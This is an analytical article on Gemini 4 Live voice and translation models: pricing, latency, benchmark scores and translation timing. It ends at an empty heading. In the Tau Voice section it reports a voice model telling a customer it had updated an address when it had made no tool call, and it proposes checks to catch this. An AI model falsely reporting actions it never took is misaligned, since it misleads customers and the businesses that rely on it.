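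AI Founders objects that Gemini 4 Live is effectively two products. The $0.023 price is for the fast default setting, but the 79.6% score that Google reports on Tau Voice v2, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in conversation, is for the High thinking level. High costs $4.15 an hour, or about $0.07 a minute, which is in the same range as GPT-Live-1 and Phonic.

The first half of this is right, and quoting the price and the score together misdescribes the model. The second half is less certain because the $4.15 comes from a reasoning-heavy workload, while VentureBeat's range for GPT-Live-1 leaves at most two cents a minute for the text model. GPT-6 Astra might cost much more than that on the same questions. A fair comparison would run both services on the same calls.

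### What list prices leave out

Google charges four times as much for output as for input, so a model that gives longer replies costs more to use than a concise one at the same rates. If Gemini's replies took six minutes and a rival's took four to convey the same information, the birthday call would cost another 3.6 cents. The restaurant would also pay for phone lines and its own booking software, whichever model it picked.

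Gemini 4 Live is still a preview for developers, and AI Founders notes that Google has published no uptime guarantee for it. On 3 December, Google's business platform still recommended Gemini 3.8 Live and didn't list Gemini 4 Live. On the free plan, Google's terms allow human reviewers to read what users send and what the model returns, so that plan is a poor fit for a restaurant's tests with real customers.

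The largest cost may come from calls the model fails to resolve. AI Founders recommends calculating the cost per resolved call instead of the cost per minute. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.12 a call and resolves 70% of calls, while a more expensive one costs $0.50 and resolves 80%. Each failed call goes to an employee, whose time costs $5. Including staff time, the cheap model then costs an average of $1.62 a call and the expensive one $1.50. With these figures, the extra 38 cents is worth paying if it raises the share of resolved calls by more than 7.6 percentage points.

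## How fast Gemini 4 Live begins to speak, and when it answers

Google's figure of 0.39 seconds for Gemini 4 Live matches the one on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which lists Gemini 3.8 Live at 1.18 seconds. The new delay is just under a third of the old one, as McNeal reported. However, this measures the time to the first sound of any kind. Someone who asks a restaurant whether Friday is free cares more about when the answer comes, which may be noticeably later.

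### What the test times

Artificial Analysis times each model on Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken questions. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) introduced the set, which adapts questions from Big Bench Hard, a written reasoning test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, 23 synthetic voices read the questions out. There are 250 of each of four kinds:

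- **Formal fallacies.** The model hears some premises about who is friends with whom and decides whether a conclusion follows from them.
- **Navigation.** Someone walks ten steps, turns round, walks four and then six more, and turns round again. Are they back where they started? (Yes.)
- **Object counting.** The model hears a list such as three blackberries, two strawberries, an apple and so on, and has to give the number of fruits.
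- **Web of lies.** Each person in a chain says that the previous one lies or tells the truth, and the model works out whether the last person is truthful.

Another AI model compares each reply with the official answer and marks it correct or incorrect. Three of the four kinds of question have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed on those and got every counting question wrong would still score about 37.5%.

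Artificial Analysis defines time to first audio as the average number of seconds a model takes to generate its first audio token, across the whole question set. The measurement therefore ends at the first sound, whether that sound is part of the answer or a filler such as "hmm".

The methodology doesn't specify when timing starts. It can't start at the beginning of the question, because many of these questions take ten seconds or more to read aloud. It most likely starts when the recording ends, but it could also start when the server decides that the turn has ended. The methodology doesn't mention end-of-turn detection or network delay, and the time needed to "generate" a token, taken literally, includes neither.

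The 0.39 seconds probably includes little or no wait for the end of the speaker's turn, since a detector that waits for half a second of silence would take longer than that by itself. Even if the test includes end-of-turn detection, it is an easy case, because a synthetic voice reads a finished question without the pauses people make to think.

These details affect how much faster the new model will seem on a real call. Suppose the figures leave out both delays, and a restaurant's app takes 0.5 seconds to detect the end of the customer's turn while the network adds 0.1 seconds. The customer then hears the first sound after 0.99 seconds on Gemini 4 Live and 1.78 seconds on Gemini 3.8 Live. The new model still saves 0.79 seconds, but it is 1.8 times as fast instead of three times as fast.

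An average can also hide slow replies. If 95 replies out of 100 started after 0.3 seconds and the other five after 2.1 seconds, the average would be 0.39 seconds. In a call with 20 replies, the customer would typically notice one long pause.

The figure for a single model can also change over time. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 2.33 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 at its High thinking level, and the leaderboard now lists it at 1.14 seconds. A company can speed up a model it hosts by adding hardware or improving its software, and heavy use can slow a model down. The figure for Gemini 4 Live comes from the first days after its release, so it may well change.

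### Rivals on the same questions

The table lists selected models from the leaderboard, ordered from fastest to slowest to start speaking. Brackets show the thinking level or, for GPT-Live-1, the text model behind it and that model's setting.

| Model | Time to first audio | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raon SpeechChat | 0.04 s | 57.5% |
| **Gemini 4 Live (High)** | **0.39 s** | **98.3%** |
| Deepslate Opal | 0.44 s | 85.0% |
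| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | 0.57 s | 98.8% |
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 0.80 s | 99.5% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 0.81 s | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Minimal) | 0.96 s | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1.18 s | 91.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (High) | 1.21 s | 95.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 1.34 s | 90.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 1.35 s | 97.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (High) | 2.99 s | 96.6% |
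| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 8.83 s | 99.7% |

Gemini 4 Live starts speaking sooner than any other model that scores above 90%. Raon SpeechChat starts almost instantly, but its accuracy is only 20 points better than guessing. The closest serious rival, ElevenLabs' Eleven Realtime v1 Max, starts 0.18 seconds later than Gemini 4 Live and scores half a point higher, though few callers would notice either difference.

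The improvement over Gemini 3.8 Live is larger. Gemini 3.8 Live got 83 of 1,000 questions wrong, and Gemini 4 Live got 17 wrong. The top scores are too close together to rank the models with much confidence. Grok Voice 3.0 beat Gemini 4 Live by two questions. The questions have also been public for two years, so some models may have seen them in training.

Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Live only at its High thinking level, so the fast start and the 98.3% both come from that setting. A developer doesn't have to turn down the reasoning to get a quick first sound. The lower levels might start sooner still, or they might start at the same time and reach the answer sooner.

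### Speed and accuracy in earlier models

High used to be the slower but more accurate setting, as with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. That model's accuracy scores in the table are slightly higher than those The Decoder reported in March, probably because Artificial Analysis changed its grading in May. A December update to the company's overall index did not change the Big Bench Audio scores, according to *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, a Japanese edition of its methodology.

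OpenAI's models show the same pattern, though the trade-off between speed and accuracy varies. At Minimal, GPT-Realtime-2.1 starts 0.24 seconds sooner than at High but loses nine points of accuracy, while the Mini version starts 3.4 seconds sooner and loses 12 points.

An earlier Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio Dialog, is also fairly quick, starting after 0.63 seconds, but it scores 68.6%. With thinking turned on, it scores 90.7% and takes 3.87 seconds to start.

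Gemini 4 Live breaks this pattern, since it starts speaking sooner than 3.1 Flash Live does at Minimal and is more accurate than 3.1 Flash Live is at High. Google may have made the reasoning much faster, or the model may now start talking before it has finished reasoning. We can't tell which from time to first audio, because it measures only the delay before the first sound.

Google had already built a voice model that talks while it reasons. Google DeepMind's product page *Live dialogue* describes the model as narrating its progress in real time. The description fits Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, which starts speaking after 1.35 seconds, less than half the delay of 3.1 Flash Live at High.

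### Openers

Artificial Analysis reportedly found that 95% of Gemini 4 Live's responses in its test began with an opener, a short phrase such as "Let me..." that comes before the answer. This suggests that openers account for at least part of the model's fast start. The leaderboard has no column for openers, so it doesn't give a comparable percentage for the other models.

An opener delays the answer by its own length, unless the reasoning takes even longer:

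start of the answer = time to first audio + opener, or the time when the reasoning is ready, whichever is later

Gemini 4 Live starts to speak at 0.39 seconds. If its opener lasts one second and the reasoning is ready by then, it starts to answer at 1.39 seconds. A model that starts with the answer at 1.18 seconds answers 0.21 seconds sooner, although it comes last by a wide margin on time to first audio.

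The break-even opener is 0.79 seconds long, or about two words at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute. "Let me check" takes about 1.2 seconds, so a caller would hear the answer at 1.59 seconds. "Let me think about that" takes two seconds.

If the reasoning is slow, the opener covers only part of the wait. With three seconds of reasoning, a one-second opener would end at 1.39 seconds, leaving 1.6 seconds of silence before the answer. The model could keep talking through that silence, but the answer wouldn't come any sooner.

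Gemini 3.8 Live may use openers too, so Gemini 4 Live doesn't necessarily answer later. With one-second openers on 95% of its replies, Gemini 4 Live would start its answers at 1.34 seconds on average. That is later than Gemini 3.8 Live if the older model never uses openers. If the older model uses them half the time, it would start its answers at 1.68 seconds on average, later than Gemini 4 Live.

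The share could also be much lower than 95% on ordinary calls. Most people would say "let me see" before working out whether Gwenn is lying about Phoebe, but not before giving a restaurant's opening hours.

Openers can be useful even when they don't make the answer come sooner, because they show callers that the system has heard them and is working on a reply. Silence on a phone line could mean that the model is reasoning, the connection has dropped, or the system hasn't detected the end of the turn. A caller who can't tell which may say "hello?" or repeat the question, and the app may treat that as an interruption and make the model start again.

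Openers are most useful when the wait is unavoidable, such as while a tool call to the booking system runs, and less useful before an answer the model could have given immediately. In a ten-minute call with 20 replies, a model that starts 95% of its replies with an opener would say 19 of them. At one second each, they would add less than a cent to the Gemini 4 Live bill, but hearing "Let me..." 19 times could get annoying.

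An opener can also commit the model too early. "Sure, let me book that for you" is a bad start if the restaurant is full. "Let me look" is safer because it is true whatever the booking system returns.

### Gaps between human speakers

Gemini 4 Live's 0.39-second delay is about twice the average gap before a person replies, but within the range of averages for different languages. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) timed replies to yes-or-no questions in recorded conversations in ten languages. The average gap was 0.21 seconds, and the averages for individual languages ranged from almost zero in Japanese to 0.47 seconds in Danish.

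The comparison somewhat favors the model. The human gap is the whole time from the last sound of one speaker to the first sound of the next, while the figure for Gemini 4 Live may leave out the end-of-turn wait and the network delay. Adding the 0.6 seconds assumed earlier for these two delays would make the model's gap nearly five times the human average.

People manage such short gaps because they start planning their answer before the question ends. *Neural signatures of response planning occur midway through an incoming question in conversation* (Bögels, Magyari and Levinson, 2015) reports recordings of people's brain activity during a quiz. Participants began planning within half a second of being able to work out the answer, sometimes several seconds before the question ended.

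A voice model can get a similar head start, because the app sends it the sound while the customer is still speaking. The head start is smaller on Big Bench Audio than it might be elsewhere. In the test's "web of lies" questions, each new sentence can reverse the result, so the model can't prepare a final answer until it hears the last sentence.

A model that starts quickly may start too soon. Artificial Analysis checks for this with part of Full Duplex Bench, which tests how often a model stays quiet during a pause, takes its turn when the speaker has finished, responds to an interruption, and keeps talking when the listener only says "mm-hmm". Gemini 4 Live got 94.5% of these right, slightly below Gemini 3.8 Live at 96.1% but far above 3.1 Flash Live, which got 74.3% at High. The faster start hasn't made the new model much worse at turn-taking, at least on recorded test cases.

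### How people react to delay and fillers

Silence before a reply can change how people interpret it. In *The interaction of inter-turn silence with prosodic cues in listener perceptions of "trouble" in conversation*, Roberts, Francis and Morgan (2006) played listeners simulated phone calls between friends. One friend made a request and the other agreed with "sure" or "yeah" after a silence of 0, 0.6 or 1.2 seconds. The longer the silence, the less willing listeners rated the second friend to be.

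By that standard, the difference between 0.39 and 1.18 seconds is large enough to matter. But the listeners were judging humans, and a caller who knows the voice is a machine may blame the pause on slow software rather than reluctance.

In *How quickly should communication robots respond?* (Shiwa and colleagues, 2008), people talked to a robot that replied after different delays. They liked a one-second delay better than a shorter or longer one, and their ratings levelled off at two seconds. In another experiment, the robot said "etto", roughly the Japanese for "well...", before a slow reply, which made people's impression of a long delay less negative. This supports using openers before slow answers, but not before nearly every reply. The study is also old and used a physical robot, and people's expectations of machines have changed since.

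The most relevant recent evidence comes from live calls. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes a blind comparison in which paid participants carry out the same task, such as ordering a takeaway, with two models and then choose the one they preferred. The company uses the votes to score the models with Elo, the chess rating system, with GPT-Realtime-1.5 fixed at 1,000.

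In August, Artificial Analysis found that models with a shorter time to first audio generally scored higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, on its Minimal setting, led with 1,046 points and started speaking after 0.96 seconds. GPT-Realtime-2, on its High setting, scored 914 points and took 1.14 seconds, while Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus scored 699 points and took 1.54 seconds.

The link is weaker than these examples suggest. 3.1 Flash Live at High placed second, with 1,014 points, despite a delay of about three seconds. Across the 25 models on the current leaderboard with both a delay and an Elo score, the correlation between the two is only about −0.1. It strengthens to about −0.4, a moderate link, when 3.1 Flash Live at High is left out, but that means excluding the model that fits the pattern worst.

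The two settings of 3.1 Flash Live are a useful comparison because they share the same underlying model. High is two seconds slower in the timing test, yet it now trails Minimal by only 15 points, so people would choose Minimal in about 52% of direct comparisons. Callers may not mind the wait, but more likely they never experienced it, since a question about a pool's opening hours needs far less reasoning than a logic puzzle. If so, delays on Big Bench Audio, including Gemini 4 Live's 0.39 seconds, are a poor guide to delays on everyday calls.

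Callers like Gemini 4 Live less than its speed would suggest. It scores 949 points, against 1,063 for Gemini 3.8 Live, so people would prefer the older, slower model about 66% of the time. Artificial Analysis publishes a score only if its 95% confidence interval extends at most 75 points either way. Even if both intervals were that wide, the 114-point gap would be slightly larger than chance would normally produce.

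Openers could be part of the reason. Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, which also talks while it reasons, has 927 points, while the other three Gemini entries all have more than 1,060. But these models also differ in voice, tone and how they handle the task, and Artificial Analysis reported in August that the preferred models tended to sound more natural as well as respond quickly. Testing whether openers lower the score would require running the same model with and without them.

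### Measuring the time to a useful answer

A better measurement would run from the end of the caller's last word to the first word that helps answer the question. For "Is Friday free?", the clock would stop at "yes", "no" or "only after nine", but not at "Let me check". The measurement should use a recording from the caller's phone so that it includes end-of-turn detection and network delay. Software can timestamp each word in a transcript, and a person or a second model can mark where the answer starts.

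Long replies make the answer harder to time because a model may reason aloud and mention a wrong answer before it settles on the right one. Artificial Analysis faced the same problem in grading, and in May it updated its judge to recognise a correct final answer even when the model first discusses incorrect alternatives. A timing test would need the same rule and would have to run the clock until the model gives its final answer.

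Speed and accuracy could then be combined in a single figure, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly within two seconds. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at Minimal couldn't score above 71.3% on Big Bench Audio, however fast it was. At High it would score poorly because it takes more than two seconds, on average, to start speaking. A model that says "Let me..." after 0.39 seconds but answers after 2.5 would get no credit for starting early.

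Time to first audio would still be worth reporting alongside this, because it measures how long the caller waits without knowing whether the system has heard them. Replies that depend on a tool call need a separate figure, because they include the booking system's delay as well as the model's.

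## Tests of Gemini 4 Live on multi-step spoken tasks

The main evidence that Gemini 4 Live can complete a task by voice is its 79.6% score on Tau Voice v2. In this benchmark, the model plays a customer-service agent who takes a call from a simulated customer and has to look up and change records. Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents, built the benchmark. Artificial Analysis runs it on models from different companies, and the 79.6% that Google reported is consistent with its results.

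### The simulated phone call

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the benchmark, which has 278 tasks: 114 for an online shop, 114 for a telecom company and 50 for an airline. The model gets the company's policies and a set of tools. According to Sierra's *τ-voice*, the tasks, tools and grading software are identical to those in an older benchmark for text agents, so voice scores can be compared directly with text scores.

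GPT-4.1 writes the caller's words, and a speech synthesiser reads them out in one of seven voices with different accents. Software then adds background chatter or traffic, plays a ringing phone or barking dog about once a minute, compresses the audio as an ordinary phone line would, and drops about 2% of it. The caller coughs and sometimes says "hold on" to someone else in the room. While the model being tested is talking, a separate language model decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt.

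The two sides exchange audio in 0.2-second slices. The simulation's clock stops between slices, so the simulated caller can use a slow, capable language model without adding silence to the call.

At the end, software compares the company's database with the correct final state. For some tasks, a language model also checks that the agent told the caller the right things. There is no partial credit, so a model that cancels the right order but doesn't issue the refund fails.

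### A call about a jigsaw puzzle

Ray and colleagues print excerpts from a three-minute call to Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, with street noise in the background. The customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address.

The customer starts to explain that there are two problems, and the model says "Hello!" in the middle of the word "problems". About a minute later, the model asks which to do first, and the customer cuts in with "Jigsaw first." The model correctly stops talking, but then says nothing for five seconds. When the customer says "Give me a moment" to someone else, the model breaks off to answer "Sure, take your time." Later the customer says "mm-hmm", and the model correctly continues its sentence.

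Over the whole call, the customer interrupts eight times and the model interrupts five times. These interruptions don't directly affect the grade. The model passes if the database ends up with the right exchange and the right address, and the model has told the customer whatever the task required. A model can therefore score well on Tau Voice and still be unpleasant to talk to, which may partly explain why Gemini 4 Live does better here than in the Speech Agent Arena's preference votes.

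### Why earlier models failed

Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio passed 31% of tasks with clean audio and 26% under realistic conditions. xAI's model, the best of the three voice models in the study, passed 51% and 38%. GPT-5, working in text, passed 85%.

Ray and colleagues also added each difficulty separately on the shop tasks, where Google's model passed 45% of tasks with clean audio. Accents lowered its pass rate by one percentage point, noise by four, and interruptions and other turn-taking by 11. Google's models have since improved at turn-taking. On Artificial Analysis' turn-taking test, a December 2025 preview of 2.5 Flash Native Audio scored 44.0%, and Gemini 4 Live scored 94.5%. This improvement probably accounts for some of the rise in Google's Tau Voice scores.

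Two people examined 91 failed calls to find the first serious mistake in each. They attributed 77 of the mistakes to the voice model and 14 to the simulated caller. The voice model's mistakes included 29 errors of reasoning and 26 of hearing. The most common obstacle was identifying the customer. The models got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out, and then could not go any further.

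Another 12 were hallucinations. In one call, the model told the customer "I've updated your shipping address" without having made any tool call.

### What changed in version 2

The table compares the test in Ray and colleagues' paper with the version that Artificial Analysis now runs.

| | First version | Tau Voice v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 278 | 150, with 50 for each type of company |
| Attempts at each task | One, or two for the shop | Three |
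| Language model behind the caller | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
| Caller's voices | Seven | Two |
| Longest call | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |

Artificial Analysis also discards any call in which the simulated caller contradicts its instructions, and reruns it up to three times. This is fairer to the models, since the simulated caller caused about one in seven of the failures that Ray and colleagues examined.

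The published rules for v2 don't specify how much noise there is or how often the caller interrupts, so we can't tell whether 79.6% is closer to a clean-audio score or a realistic one. v2 also uses only two voices, which makes it weaker evidence about callers with different accents. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores between the two versions.

### The scores

The table combines the three reported v2 scores with figures from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. The v2 scores marked "about" are estimates, explained below. The last column is from a separate test with human callers.

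| Model | First version | Tau Voice v2 | Success with human callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 82.8% | 87.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 74.5% | 80.4% | 88.3% |
| **Gemini 4 Live (High)** | **75.0%** | **79.6%** | **90.8%** |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | about 67% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 68.6% | about 65% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | about 36% | 94.6% |
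| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (High) | 37.7% | about 32% | 73.1% |

The 0.8-point gap between GPT-Live-1 and Gemini 4 Live is too small to show which model is better. Each v2 score covers 450 calls, so the gap amounts to fewer than four calls. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish a margin of error for v2, but a standard calculation that treats the calls as independent gives about ±4 points for a score near 80%. If a model always got the same result on all three attempts at a task, there would effectively be only 150 results, and the margin would be about ±6 points.

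The test setup also differed slightly between the two models. GPT-Live-1 received extra instructions to pass reasoning and tool calls to its text model, and its simulated caller ran in a different mode. On the first version, Gemini 4 Live scored half a point higher, but Artificial Analysis had based GPT-Live-1's score on a single trial in November.

Phonic's lead of 7.5 points, or about 34 calls, is probably real. A lead that large would be unusual by chance if the calls are independent, but not if there are only 150 separate results. Phonic 1.1 led by a similar amount on the first version.

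### The 14% improvement

The improvement reported at launch was 14%, which could mean 14 percentage points or a score 14% higher. It could also refer to either of the two 3.8 models. The leaderboard's summary figures don't include v2 scores, but readers can calculate them from its overall index.

The index is the plain average of four results: Big Bench Audio, Tau Voice v2, success with human callers, and an Arena score. The Arena score converts a model's Elo into the share of votes it would be expected to win against a model with 800 points. For Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking:

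Tau Voice v2 = 4 × 79.1 − 97.7 − 86.0 − 67.5 = 65.2

The same calculation gives 79.5% for Gemini 4 Live, 80.5% for GPT-Live-1 and 87.0% for Phonic 1.1, all within 0.2 points of the reported scores. Artificial Analysis freezes the Elo it uses in the index, so the Elo now on the leaderboard might not be the one used for Extended Thinking, though it works for the other three models.

Gemini 4 Live scores about 14.4 percentage points higher than Extended Thinking, or 22% higher in relative terms. The 14% figure is therefore almost certainly in percentage points, with Extended Thinking as the baseline. Plain Gemini 3.8 Live scores only about 36%, so anyone upgrading from it should see a much larger improvement on this kind of task.

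### Whether the speed and the score occur together

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, attributed the 79.6% to high thinking, the same setting at which Gemini 4 Live starts speaking after 0.39 seconds.

However, the two figures come from different tests. The Big Bench Audio questions used for timing involve no tools, company policies or earlier conversation. The delay during a Tau Voice call could be longer, but Artificial Analysis hasn't published it. Ray and colleagues did measure delays during the calls themselves and reported 1.14 seconds for Google's model, the average of the time it took to reply and the time it took to stop when interrupted.

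That wait would still be shorter than the wait on many real calls, because the simulated tools return results instantly, whereas a restaurant's booking system takes time to respond.

Gemini 4 Live has no published Tau Voice score at its lower thinking levels. A developer who lowers the thinking level to save money shouldn't expect the same 79.6% score, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Live fell from 37.7% at High to 26.2% at Minimal on the first version of the benchmark.

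### Tests with human callers

The Speech Agent Arena also measures whether the models do what its human participants ask. Fifteen of its 35 scenarios involve tools. In one, the participant books a dental check-up for Tuesday at 9:30 or the earliest free morning, and in another they order two pizzas and a side for less than $45 including delivery. A model succeeds if it makes the right final tool call with the right details, even if it made mistakes earlier.

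Gemini 4 Live succeeds in 90.8% of these calls and Gemini 3.8 Live in 94.6%, but this difference doesn't show that the older model is better. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gave a 95% confidence interval of 85.2% to 92.6% for a model that scored 89.4%. If the intervals for the two Google models are about as wide, they overlap.

Gemini 3.8 Live does surprisingly well here, given that it failed nearly two-thirds of the Tau Voice v2 tasks. This is probably because booking a check-up takes little reasoning, while many Tau Voice tasks combine several requests with rules about what the agent may do. Background reasoning, which plain 3.8 Live lacks, helps much more with that kind of task.

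The Arena is the more relevant test for the restaurant, whose callers mostly want to book a table. Its results give no reason to think that Gemini 4 Live would complete more bookings than Gemini 3.8 Live, which cost about a fifth as much per hour in Artificial Analysis' measurements. An online shop that handles exchanges and refunds has a much stronger reason to upgrade.

Callers' preferences are a poor predictor of either kind of success. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at the Minimal setting, which callers liked best in August, completed 74.6% of its tasks, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 had the highest completion rate, at 94.7%.

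### Other benchmarks

Google's March results on ComplexFuncBench and Audio MultiChallenge are for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, so they don't apply to Gemini 4 Live. Ray and colleagues point out that Audio MultiChallenge gives the model a conversation of several turns but grades only one reply.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real people, which avoids a weakness of Tau Voice, its synthetic speech. The recordings contain five kinds of disfluency (hesitations, false starts and similar breaks in speech), and the tasks require several linked tool calls. The study covered Google's 2.5 and 3.1 Live models. A run on Gemini 4 Live would show how it handles a customer who says "a table for four, no, sorry, five".

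Artificial Analysis has also added two tests from the same family as Tau Voice. One has 97 banking tasks, in which the model must search 698 documents for the relevant policy. The other has 200 tasks that test whether the model can correctly take down a single detail, such as a name, phone number or medication. The model does each task three times, with ordinary audio, a noisy line and heavily altered speech, and gets credit only if it is right every time. This test is useful for a restaurant, which may be unable to confirm a booking if the phone number is wrong. The main leaderboard doesn't include scores for either test.

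### What simulated callers miss

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated caller is more patient than a real one and has a perfect memory. It also reads a transcript of the model's words instead of listening to them, so it can't mishear a time or a price. The researchers found the models' speech intelligible in all 91 calls they reviewed, but a customer on a bad line might have trouble understanding it.

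The tests are only in English, and they don't measure tone or customer satisfaction. Discarding calls in which the caller goes off script, as v2 does, also makes the tests easier than real calls, where customers contradict themselves and the agent has to find out what they meant.

Most of these differences make the test easier than real life, but the choice of tasks may make it harder. GPT-5 failed 15% of the tasks in text. Ray and colleagues compared voice models with text models, not with human staff, so we don't know how many tasks an experienced employee would get right.

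### What a failure rate near one in five means for a business

Gemini 4 Live passes 79.6% of the tasks in Tau Voice v2, so it would fail about 204 of every 1,000 calls of similar difficulty. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on which calls fail. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a newer benchmark for voice agents, uses Pass^k, the probability that a model succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. For a model with a 79.6% pass rate, Pass^3 would be about 50% if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, but 79.6% if the model always passed the same tasks and always failed the others.

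A model that fails the same tasks every time is much easier to use than one that fails at random. If it always fails when a customer wants to split a refund between two cards, the shop can send those calls to an employee, which it can't do when failures are random. Artificial Analysis already runs each v2 task three times, so it could publish a figure for this consistency without running new tests.

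The shop also needs to know whether anyone notices the failure. If the model says it can't find an order, the customer can ask for a person, and an employee spends a few minutes helping. If the model says it has changed the delivery address but hasn't, the customer hangs up satisfied and the parcel goes to the wrong place.

Software can catch some of these errors by comparing what the model told the customer with the tool calls that succeeded. If the model said it made a change but the record didn't change, an employee can call the customer back. This check wouldn't catch a change to the wrong order, so the model should also read the details back and wait for a "yes" before it changes anything, although this makes every call a little longer.

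## How Gemini 4 Live Translate works and how well it was measured

Gemini 4 Live Translate starts speaking sooner than its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, but then runs further behind the speaker. GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) reports both results from Google's own evaluation. The initial wait, from when the speaker starts to when the spoken translation starts, fell from 3.20 seconds to 1.83. The ongoing lag after that rose from 4.00 seconds to 4.81.

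Google's launch claims, as McNeal relays them, include the shorter initial wait but not the longer lag. The lag probably matters more to anyone who listens to more than a sentence or two.

### Why a late verb forces a choice

Researchers call this simultaneous speech translation. Google's *Live translation with Gemini Live API* compares the translation model to an interpreter and a conversational model to an assistant. If a German customer asks whether Friday is free, the assistant looks up the answer, while the interpreter only repeats the question in English.

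Suppose the customer says "Ich habe den Tisch für Samstag gestern telefonisch storniert." Word for word, that is "I have the table for Saturday yesterday by phone cancelled." English needs "cancelled" straight after "I", but in German it comes last. Until then the sentence could just as well end in "bestätigt" (confirmed). At 150 words a minute, the nine words take 3.6 seconds, so the translator has three seconds of speech about a table and doesn't know what happened to it. It can do one of these:

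- Wait for the verb. The translation will be right, but the listener hears nothing for at least 3.6 seconds.
- Guess. "I confirmed the table" can start after about a second, and here it would be wrong.
- Rearrange the English. "About the table for Saturday: I cancelled it by phone yesterday" can start after 2.4 seconds, when the speaker has said "Samstag". It sounds slightly odd, but it is safe.

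A wrong guess is worse in speech than in writing. Live captions can replace a word on the screen, but a spoken translation can only be corrected with more speech, such as "sorry, cancelled", which puts it further behind. *Babelfish* (2026), a report on an open translation model, says that starting early risks "irreversible errors". Google has tended to wait in Meet, its video-call service. Google's *Learn about Speech Translation* warns users that translations arrive a few seconds late "for completeness".

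Japanese and Hindi also usually put the verb at the end, so translation into those languages has the opposite problem. An English speaker who says "I cancelled the table for Saturday by phone yesterday" finishes the word "cancelled" after 0.8 seconds and the sentence after 3.6. A Hindi translation in the usual word order puts the verb after everything else, so even a translator that needed no computing time would say it at least 2.8 seconds after the speaker did. Some of the ongoing lag therefore comes from grammar, and faster hardware won't remove it.

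### How a model decides when to speak

Researchers describe the choice as a series of "read" and "write" decisions. Several times a second, the model either takes in more speech (read) or produces the next piece of the translation (write). Published systems differ mostly in how they decide between the two.

The simplest rule, called wait-k, keeps the translation a fixed number of steps behind the speaker, so the system waits equally long whether the next word is easy or hard to translate, such as a German verb. Under another rule, the system translates everything heard so far, translates it again when more speech arrives, and says only the words on which the two translations agree.

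Adaptive rules wait longer where the sentence requires it. One kind uses attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its input. If the next word depends heavily on the last moment of sound, the model should probably take in more audio before it outputs that word. *Attention-Based Adaptive Policies for Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation* (2026) tested such rules on translation from French and Spanish into English. At similar quality, one of them was about a second faster than wait-k and two seconds faster than the agreement rule.

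Another rule in the same study produced output so early that its average delay when translating from Spanish was −0.3 seconds. The delay can be negative because it is measured against an imaginary translator that keeps perfect pace with the speaker. Translating this early reduced quality to a score of 17.29 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

A developer can also train the timing into the model. *SimulS2ST-Omni* (2026) uses training examples that mark when to wait and when to speak. *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech* (2026) uses rewards instead. The model earns the minimum reward for speed unless its translation first passes a quality threshold, so it can't score well with fast but wrong translations. By contrast, *SimulU* (2026) adds a timing rule to an existing speech-to-speech model with no extra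 training.

Adaptive models can also wait too long. *Regularized Entropy Information Adaptation with Temporal-Awareness Networks for Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2026) describes a "read loop", in which the model keeps choosing to wait until the speaker has finished. The researchers found this uncommon, but if it happened, a listener would hear a long silence and then the whole translation at once.

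### What Google is known to use

Google has published one method in some detail, for the translator it put into Meet and the Pixel 10 phone in 2025. It translates speech directly into speech, without a cascade. Training data is hard to find because few recordings exist of the same person saying the same thing in two languages at the same pace. Google Research's *Real-time speech-to-speech translation* describes how the company made its own data by running recordings through existing speech recognition and speech synthesis, aligning each translation in time with the original, and discarding the examples it couldn't align. A model trained on this data learns what to say and how long to wait before saying it.

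The system ran about two seconds behind the speaker. Slator's *Google Reveals ‘Secret Sauce’ Behind Its AI Live Speech Translation* dates the publication to 19 November 2025, months after the system began running in Google's products. Google had announced it in May with English and Spanish, whose fairly similar word order makes a short delay much easier to achieve.

In heise online's interview *Google Real-Time Translator*, Google's Niklas Blum said the model itself determines when to output the translation. He also said the architecture relies on AudioLM, a Google framework for generating audio tokens. At the time, Google used specialised models for translation and Gemini for generating speech.

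It is unclear how much of this applies to the current model. When Gemini 3.5 Live Translate came out in June, SiliconANGLE (2026) described its architecture as new. The current model, like Gemini 4 Live, builds mainly on the general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro. Even so, Google probably trained it on time-aligned recordings like those it made for Meet, because the model has to learn its timing from some kind of data.

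### Initial wait and ongoing lag

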